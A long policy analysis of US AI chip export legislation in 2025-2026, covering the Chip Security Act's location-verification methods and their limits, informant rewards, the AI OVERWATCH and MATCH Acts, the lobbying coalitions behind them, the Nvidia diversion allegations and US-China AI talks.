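The Chip Security Act is about where advanced chips go after they are sold, while the GAIN AI Act was about which customers could buy them first. BIS can refuse to license a shipment to China, but it has no routine way to learn whether chips sold to a data center in Malaysia are still there a month later. The bill would require exporters to provide some way to check.

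Hardly anyone still disputes that chips are smuggled into China. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

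### What the bill requires

Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that, before export, every advanced chip be equipped with a way to verify its location. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version, and his first cosponsors included Moolenaar, LaHood and the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster.

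The House version became more flexible. A July redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the deadline to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The second change matters because an auditor who visits a data center can help secure a chip that has no tracking software.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a new version as an amendment to the House defense bill, and by November the act was one of three chip measures under consideration for the Senate's defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has the June text, which differs from Cotton's in several ways:

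| Subject | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Accepted methods | Location verification on the chip or product | On-site audits, statements from trusted operators, location checks by a remote server, or another method Commerce accepts |
| Products covered | Advanced chips and computers on the export control list | Only those designed or marketed for data centers |
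| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required from license holders | Commerce may require them |
| Later study of stronger measures | Had to cover checks on what chips are computing and ways to alter stolen chips | Names neither |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rules would unduly burden American competitiveness and two other conditions hold |

Companies that design or export chips would do most of the work. A company that only manufactures them, like TSMC, would be exempt. Commerce could ask for different methods in different regions, so an American cloud company might only have to certify that it still controlled the chips in its data center abroad, while a less familiar buyer might face audits. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. These provisions would not apply to chips in the United States.

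### Timing a reply

Remote location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection. The challenge can be a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The signature shows which chip replied, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

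If the round trip takes *t* seconds and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than *vt*/2. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, for example, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, which puts the chip within 1,000 km. In a vacuum it covers about 300 km per millisecond, which puts the chip within 1,500 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer because radio and satellite links can carry a signal faster than fiber.

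If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip therefore cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. A smuggler cannot get around this by routing the reply through a computer in Singapore, because the challenge still has to reach the chip in China and the signature has to come back.

A slow reply shows much less about where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes Beijing, or it could be nearby on a congested network. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so these checks are good at confirming that a chip is where it should be but poor at finding one that is not. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

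Verifying a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out the chip being in China. That time would have to cover any network delay and the chip's signing of the challenge.

### What the checks miss, and what they cost

A smuggler's easiest response to location checks is to disconnect the chip. The server then stops receiving replies, but that doesn't show whether the chip is in Shenzhen, in a repair shop or broken, so someone still has to investigate. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concluded that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that the checks' "significant shortcomings" had received too little attention. It recommended combining the checks with physical inspections.

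*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rated the timing method highly but pointed out that it reveals little during shipping and storage, before anyone installs the chip. The method also doesn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data center, they will all pass, because they are in Malaysia. And if someone manages to extract a chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore could sign challenges on behalf of a chip in China.

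Inspections also have weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 case in which prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they conspired to ship servers to China and left dummies with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A dummy that fooled someone reading stickers still could not sign a challenge, which is a good reason to use both methods.

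Cost estimates cover different things. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, early research on the idea, put the cost of setting up a purely software-based system and running it for several years at under $1 million. CSET expected a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

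The budget office also said that the bill's new mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That figure leaves out most of what Nvidia might have to spend. Companies already need a license to export these chips, and approval is not presumed, so the office did not count new license conditions as mandates. It counted only requests for information from companies that do not need a license.

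### Where the idea came from

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank concerned with managing the risks of advanced AI. An early IAPS paper found timing checks to be the most promising method, suggested combining them with a central chip registry, and urged chip designers to start experimenting voluntarily. Cotton's bill required location checks and allowed Commerce to keep a record that would work much like the proposed registry. Huizenga's 2026 text went further and listed "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" among the accepted methods.

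The resemblance is close, but it does not show that IAPS drafted the bill or persuaded Cotton to introduce it. Groups outside AI safety also supported the idea. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended a software version a month after Cotton introduced the bill, and the Foundation for American Innovation and the conservative Heritage Foundation both published arguments for the bill. In Heritage's piece, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) noted that developers had already demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100.

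Among the institutes that studied chip tracking, CSET has the clearest financial tie to AI safety, since Open Philanthropy was its main funder for years. But CSET was the most cautious about what tracking could achieve, and its report came out more than a year after the bill. Its work is therefore poor evidence for the theory that AI safety funders paid for a ready-made case for the act.

### Could the same tool verify a treaty?

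The bill's sponsors wanted it for enforcement. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in March 2026 that it was "about winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Some researchers also had in mind an agreement that governments might one day make to limit the training of dangerous AI. Each government would need a way to check that the others were complying, and tracking chips could help because large training runs need large numbers of them.

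Avellar and Grunewald openly argue, in the summary of a guide for policymakers, that export controls offer a chance to test mechanisms that could later support international agreements on AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* indicates a similar interest in its title. Neither Cotton's bill nor Huizenga's amendment mentions such an agreement, so a member of Congress could vote for the act without knowing about this second purpose. But it is hard to call the purpose a secret, since anyone who read the research could find it.

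There is a reasonable case for the claim. The timing method gives no country an advantage, because China could set up its own landmark servers and measure the same delays. Engineers running the system would learn how often legitimately held chips fail to reply and how smugglers try to cheat. The system would also cover chips exported to third countries. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limits, neither would want someone to build a large secret data center elsewhere, and a record of chip locations would help them notice one.

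The system in the bill would still fall far short of verifying a treaty. It exempts chips in the United States, so China could not use it to check the American labs it would most want to check. Washington could not use it to monitor AI systems that Chinese companies train on Huawei chips. The system also verifies only location. If it confirmed that 50,000 chips were in an approved building, officials would know that the owner could train a powerful model there, but not whether the owner was doing so. Cotton's bill would at least have required officials to study ways of checking what chips were computing, which is much closer to what a treaty would need, but Huizenga's text no longer includes that requirement.

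A treaty would also need stronger protection against cheating. Avellar and Grunewald reasonably argue that an export check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. Smugglers care about cost because they want to make a profit. A government that thinks its survival depends on a secret training run would spend far more, and it could assign its best engineers to extract the keys. Stopping such a government might take physical changes to the chips, which the June text does not direct Commerce to require.

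Location checks also face a problem of trust. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists the Chinese government among their opponents. Beijing would have little reason to accept a system originally meant to keep chips from China, with a design held by an American company and servers run by an operator that an American agency approves. CSET's recommendation that a third party run the servers would not solve this, because BIS would certify the third party.

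A version for a treaty would need equipment that both governments could inspect and rules that applied in both countries. Experience with export checks could help engineers build it. But the checks could also make Beijing more suspicious of any chip that reports to a foreign server, especially if the first version leads to arrests and canceled shipments. Avellar and Grunewald are convincing about the engineering, which is most of what they claim, but supporters who expect trust to follow would need a separate argument.

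### The objections from Nvidia and the chip industry

Industry groups first attacked the bill as impractical. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to have experts study their feasibility before legislating, Transformer reported. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

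However, Foster, one of the bill's cosponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

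Nvidia's own actions then made it difficult to keep calling location checks infeasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. A year later, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products for BIS audits. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the tool would help detect smuggling but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia could still argue that a company should choose its own method, but CSET saw a conflict of interest in letting chip companies run the system.

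The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that adding location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips power. Supporters reply that the timing method relies on features that many chips already have for proving their identity. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because the software that handles the challenges could still contain mistakes. Huizenga's amendment would have officials examine the risk of new vulnerabilities when they later consider stronger measures.

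Nvidia has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", which overstates what the bill does. The clause it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The clause does not ban kill switches, and Huizenga's text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The accurate claim that the bill does not require kill switches would have been enough to answer Nvidia.

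A timing check can reveal roughly where a chip is without reading any of the customer's data, and the seller of a large computer system usually knows where it is going anyway. But foreign customers might still worry about surveillance, because the bill would also let the American government keep a record of who uses each chip. Transformer argued that Nvidia's complaints about backdoors and about tracking both reflected a fear that foreign buyers would stop trusting its chips and buy elsewhere.

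Cotton's bill suggested that chips with security features could go to more countries, in larger shipments and with less delay. Huizenga's version asks officials to recommend where they could loosen controls on such chips. Nvidia might well gain sales from this. Better tracking could therefore increase the supply of chips in the rest of the world even if it reduced China's. For a safety group, that weakens one of the original reasons for controlling chips, which was to limit how many companies and governments could build dangerous AI.

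Some of the bill's supporters have commercial interests too. GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, endorsed the bill in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a joint paper with ASF. The company knows the subject but would also benefit if Congress created a new market for its services.

### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act takes a simpler approach to smuggling. It would set up a program at BIS to reward people who report export violations, keep their identities confidential and protect them from retaliation by their employers. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cosponsored it.

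Under the Senate bill, an informant whose tip led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected, according to NewKerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The House companion bill would pay rewards only on fines above $1 million and would let foreigners claim them, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Including foreigners matters because many of the people best placed to notice smuggling work for distributors and data centers in Asia.

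Informants could supply much of what a location check misses. A warehouse worker may see chips leave before anyone has installed them, and an accountant may know that a Chinese company is secretly behind an order. But a server can monitor thousands of chips at once, which no informant can do. The two measures would work well together, because investigators could start by asking questions about chips that fail to respond.

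The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. ARI had endorsed the bill, and Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* presented it as a crackdown on smuggling to "foreign competitors like China". Unanimous consent means that no senator objected, so it is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than a recorded vote of 100 to 0. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the bill as held at the desk in the House, which means the House had received it but not yet sent it to a committee or voted on it.

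The program could pay large rewards to people who told BIS about export violations, such as a distributor sending chips to Shenzhen, but it would cover no other kind of report. An engineer who reported that an American lab had hidden a failed safety test would get no reward.

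## The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defense bill of 2026

On December 8, 2025, five days after news broke that the GAIN AI Act had been left out of the defense bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell and is far more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 the administration eased its export rules so that officials could review applications to sell the H200 case by case. Blackwell chips remain off limits.

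On December 4, senators from both parties had tried to preempt Trump's decision by unveiling the Secure and Feasible Exports Act. The bill would have halted licenses for at least 30 months for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). The H200 was such a chip. On December 19, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which became the main response to the decision.

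### Selling chips like weapons

Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976, and Mast proposed that it review chip sales in much the same way. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving an export of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval.

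The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) lists several other conditions. The administration would need a national strategy on adversaries' access to such chips before it allowed any exports to them. It would also need verifiable safeguards against military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses, and would have to ensure that the sales did not leave American buyers short, which was the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. Trusted American companies would get faster approval for exports to allies. None of the listed conditions concerns whether the buyer tests its AI models for dangerous capabilities.

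The bill would give Congress only limited power to block a sale, because the president could veto a joint resolution and probably would if his own officials wanted to approve the sale. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The Tom's Hardware headline *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, published when Mast's committee advanced the bill in January, is slightly misleading because the president would keep his veto. The review would still force the administration to disclose a sale in advance, and 30 days of attention might stop a sale to an embarrassing buyer.

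The stronger part of the bill bans the sale of the best chips outright. Jim Banks introduced the Senate version in late April 2026, with Elizabeth Warren, Tom Cotton and three other senators as cosponsors. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the sponsors said the bill would write into law Trump's own prohibition on exporting the most capable chips. This was a clever way to present a bill that would constrain Trump. He had already floated the sale of a cut-down Blackwell chip, and a statute would stop him from changing his mind about the full version.

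By July the sponsors had accepted a ban of 18 months instead of two years. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the version under negotiation in December would ban chips of Blackwell's caliber for at least 18 months and give Congress the 30-day review of other advanced chips. The H200 would be subject to the review, not the ban. The bill, written in response to the H200 decision, would therefore leave that decision in place unless Congress could assemble a veto-proof majority against it.

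If the ban began in January 2027, it could expire in July 2028. Chinese developers could still use smuggled chips, Huawei's chips and any H200s that Washington licensed, so the ban would not give America an 18-month lead. The short ban would cover the most important period for someone who expects dangerous AI before 2028, but would be much less useful to someone who expects it in the 2030s.

### The machines and the cloud

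Congress considered two other bills alongside the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Chip Security Act would require location checks, audits or similar tracking for exported chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and is aimed at allies as much as at China, because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell some of the most important ones. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to bring their export controls into line with America's.

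Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light. Western controls already keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. China still has older deep ultraviolet immersion machines and can use them to make capable but less efficient chips. The MATCH Act would restrict further sales of this older equipment. It would also restrict servicing, which would affect machines already in Chinese factories because they need parts and trained engineers. Negotiators softened the servicing provision. Faisal reported that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned it.

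For a safety group, the MATCH Act addresses an old objection to chip controls, that China will make its own chips. The package goes further than Saif Khan's 2019 proposal for CSET because it would deny China the best chips as well as the machines to make them.

Allies would bear part of the cost. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. In July, Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

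A new version of the Remote Access Security Act, the 2024 bill on renting chips through the cloud, did not advance as a separate bill. But the AI OVERWATCH Act came to include language, backed by Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. That language overlaps with the regulation BIS issued in November.

### Who signed the letters

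On June 17, 2026, 22 people wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate to ask for five export control measures in the defense bill. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists all the signers. They signed as individuals, with their affiliations given only for identification, but the affiliations still show where most of the campaign's support came from.

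| Affiliation | Signers |
|---|---:|
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies and its lobbying arm, FDD Action | 5 |
| Hudson Institute | 3 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 2 |
| American Enterprise Institute, Heritage Foundation, Vandenberg Coalition, Jamestown Foundation, Council on Foreign Relations, Coalition for a Prosperous America, With Honor Action, American Policy Ventures and Pamir Consulting | 1 each |
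| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 1 |
| Alliance for Secure AI | 1 |
| Former national security adviser to the Speaker of the House | 1 |

Only two signers came from AI safety groups. They were Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or the AI Policy Network signed. Most of the other signers worked for think tanks and advocacy groups concerned with defense, trade or China.

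The signers called the effort "inseparable" from competition with China and warned that Chinese progress would make the race "far harder to win". They wrote about censorship, surveillance, drone warfare and chips that might contain Chinese kill switches. They did not mention loss of control over AI, or any risk from American companies' models.

They asked for the measures in the three bills, along with limits on renting chips remotely and penalties for distillation attacks, in which a company sends an American model huge numbers of queries and uses the answers to copy its abilities. By December, four of these five ideas had reached the negotiated package in some form. The fifth, penalties for distillation, does not appear in Faisal's account of the package. ARI had called for chip limits after the White House warned about distillation.

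Some of the signers also had direct access to Congress. Six days before the letter, David Feith of the Hudson Institute had testified for export controls at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation and "American dominance" (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*, prepared statement). Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs that committee, later gave the chip measures their final approval.

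In July, senators put all three bills in the manager's amendment to their defense bill, a package of changes that the bill's managers assemble and usually expect to pass together. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted, called this "a big win for China hawks" and named Banks and Warren as leaders of the push. Banks said in his office's announcement that the winner of the AI race would "determine the future of global military superiority."

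ARI endorsed all three. In Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Carson said America's leadership was at risk if competitors could get its best chips and machines, and that the bills would counter foreign actors trying to "outpace U.S. innovation". He had backed the AI OVERWATCH Act from its first day, when he called advanced chips the foundation of future militaries. Mast's announcement listed ARI, FDD Action and American Compass as supporting "industry groups", though ARI takes no corporate money.

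The Senate package still needed the House's agreement, and the House's own defense bill had no similar provisions. On August 27, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to include the "urgently needed bills" in the final law. All three groups are on the right, and no safety group joined them. The White House and the tech industry opposed the measures (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Scalise was one of the lawmakers the White House had called when it wanted the GAIN AI Act removed, so a letter from conservatives probably mattered more to him than one from ARI would have.

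### What the safety groups added

These documents show safety groups lending their names and their arguments. Their other contributions are harder to see and differ from bill to bill.

Research contributed most clearly to the Chip Security Act, through early work on location checks. The AI OVERWATCH Act draws less on such research, since its central procedure comes from arms sales law. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll on exports was useful to anyone lobbying for controls, but it covered models, not chips, and came a year and a half before Mast's bill.

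The evidence on staff is no stronger than it was for the GAIN AI Act, and consists only of the Horizon fellow's past work in Banks's office. No public document shows how much ARI or Public First Action spent on these three bills. The money may have mattered in ways that leave no trace, such as paying for the staff who explain chip thresholds to a congressional office, but nobody has produced evidence that it bought the legislation.

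### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic belongs in a separate category because it sells AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Congress in February 2026, soon after Mast's committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The company also donated to Public First Action, but it did not sign the June or August letter, and Mast did not name it among the bill's supporters.

Critics charge that a company like Anthropic gains from limits on its Chinese rivals, and it plainly could. A Chinese developer with fewer chips trains weaker models and can serve fewer customers, some of whom may buy Claude instead. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, and it may find more available if China buys fewer. Penalties for distillation would protect its products directly.

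A company that cared only about its chip supply might have kept quiet to avoid offending Nvidia. Amodei has also asked for mandatory testing that would apply to Anthropic's own models, which makes it hard to dismiss his concern as a cover for commercial interests. However, a large company can comply with testing rules more easily than a small competitor can.

Members of Congress need to know which of Anthropic's claims depend on trusting Anthropic. They can check the claim that large training runs need many chips against other sources, and Nvidia's critics and customers broadly agree on it. Anthropic's commercial interest matters much more to the claim that an American lead will be used for safety, because a leading company's customers and investors want it to stay ahead.

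### The allegations about Nvidia

By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate version that Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with it in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* was still a committee bill. The chip measures could have been dropped in the negotiations that followed, as the GAIN AI Act had been.

Then, in November, news outlets reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, and lawmakers were asking whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The suspicions about her and the company remain allegations. Huang has acknowledged the relationship, but he told senators that he never gave her sensitive information, that he had not believed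 she was a Chinese agent, and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

Lawmakers and advocates said the news had made chip legislation more likely to pass, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Huang announced on November 12 that he was stepping down, and that Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export compliance. He was chief executive again by December 3, when he testified to senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

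Opponents continued to oppose the bills. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defense bill should leave out chip controls because they would harm the American chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The proper chip restrictions are in place," and added that the administration had already curtailed remote access, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

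But the investigation soon reached the administration too. House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterward that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Meeks then asked why the administration had not warned Nvidia about its concerns or rejected applications to sell the H200.

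*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) explains why the warning mattered. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily and that Commerce never sent it the formal letter that would have required a license for those sales. If that is right, it strengthens Huang's defense and leaves Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with more to explain. Scott ordered the department to preserve its records, and his committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. The Justice Department had also issued subpoenas, according to *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

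At the December 3 hearing, Warren said that the main questions were how Huang had increased Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman reported that Scott wanted any door through which advanced chips reached China "slammed shut". Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent heavily to defeat the GAIN AI Act and asked how he could now be in favor. By then the new ban would cost the company little in the short run, since Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from weaker chips.

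Shortly before the hearing opened, Scott approved adding the three bills to the defense bill. Faisal, whose account draws on Bloomberg, reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it before it could go to Trump. The GAIN AI Act shows how much can change in private negotiations, but House leaders never agreed to that bill, so the 2026 measures were in a much stronger position.

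### How much the safety groups mattered

The safety groups deserve little credit for the November surge. Reporters and investigators drove it, and it focused on espionage, smuggling and one executive's conduct. Several of the senators who pressed Huang hardest already backed chip bills. Banks and Warren led on the AI OVERWATCH Act, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had cosponsored it, and Mike Rounds had written the bill to reward informants.

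The effect of the surge itself is less clear. The three bills had been in the Senate package since July, four months before the allegations, and the compromises on the length of the ban and on servicing look like ordinary bargaining. The scandal probably made it politically harder for House leaders and the White House to strip the measures out again. If the bills had not already been drafted, though, Congress might have responded only with hearings.

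ARI deserves some credit for that preparation. It had supported chip controls since 2024 and endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act the day Mast introduced it. But ARI had also campaigned for the GAIN AI Act in 2025, with many of the same allies, and lost. Its support therefore cannot by itself explain why the outcome looked so different in 2026, unless its lobbying had become much more effective. The H200 decision, the growing evidence of smuggling and Nvidia's loss of standing are better explanations. The bills' sponsors were all hawks, and the June letter would still have had 20 names and the same five requests without its two safety signers.

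## Supporting chip controls and talks with China at the same time

In January 2025 Brad Carson of ARI wanted Washington to "play hardball" with its adversaries on AI. By May 2026 he was also urging it to talk to China, while ARI still supported chip controls. ARI welcomed talks with Beijing in mid-May and within a week celebrated a Senate vote against chip smuggling. In June its executive director signed the letter asking Congress for five export control measures.

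Other groups had held both positions for longer. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had proposed a "grand bargain" with China a year earlier, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund already listed American leadership of global cooperation on safe AI among its priorities. In 2026 Trump began meeting Xi Jinping, with four meetings expected that year, so a group could now support negotiation without opposing the president.

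### Two polls before the Beijing summit

Americans for Responsible Innovation published its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) in the week of the first meeting, in Beijing. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8-10, with a margin of error of 4 points. Of those surveyed, 77 percent supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, 9 percent opposed it and 14 percent were unsure.

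The question described an agreement very favorable to the United States. Trump would sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". The rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons and keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons. America, not China, would set the global standard.

ARI described the result more mildly. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reported that the 77 percent supported Trump "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China". A second press release that week said they supported the two countries negotiating rules against terrorist misuse. Neither description mentioned forcing China to accept American rules. The margin of error covers only chance differences between samples, not the effect of an advocacy group choosing the question. The poll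 is decent evidence that Republican voters would let Trump negotiate if he seemed to be winning, but poor evidence that they would accept a deal in which America also gave something up.

American Compass, which wants to ban advanced chip sales to China, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 registered voters a few days earlier. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), 58 percent wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China, 33 percent would allow sales of only less advanced chips, and 9 percent would allow sales of the best ones. Yet 66 percent of the same voters wanted Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation, while 12 percent wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies.

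American Compass classed 39 percent of respondents as strong China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. This group still preferred the deal by 55 to 24 percent, so about a fifth of all respondents were strong hawks who wanted closer economic ties. The question did not cover AI rules, so the result is not evidence for ARI's figure. But American Compass favors separating the two economies, which makes its finding about the summit easier to believe than a result that supported its position would be.

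### What the governments wrote down

The Beijing summit ended without a signed agreement on AI. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the talks would cover best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors, Semafor reported. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, but gave no agenda.

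Expectations were low. The two governments had last held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that those talks produced no joint statement, project or rules.

ARI applauded the new plan anyway. In Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Welcomes U.S.-China AI Safety Talks*, Carson compared China to a neighbor "storing gasoline next to a bonfire" and said that you need to have a serious conversation with that neighbor, however good your own smoke alarms are. ARI hoped the talks would limit AI cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and keep humans responsible for offensive operations that use AI. It also wanted both countries to be more open about their AI cyber capabilities and to have a direct line for reporting incidents. Its statement did not mention loss of control over AI.

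The first round took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. After the visit, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents.

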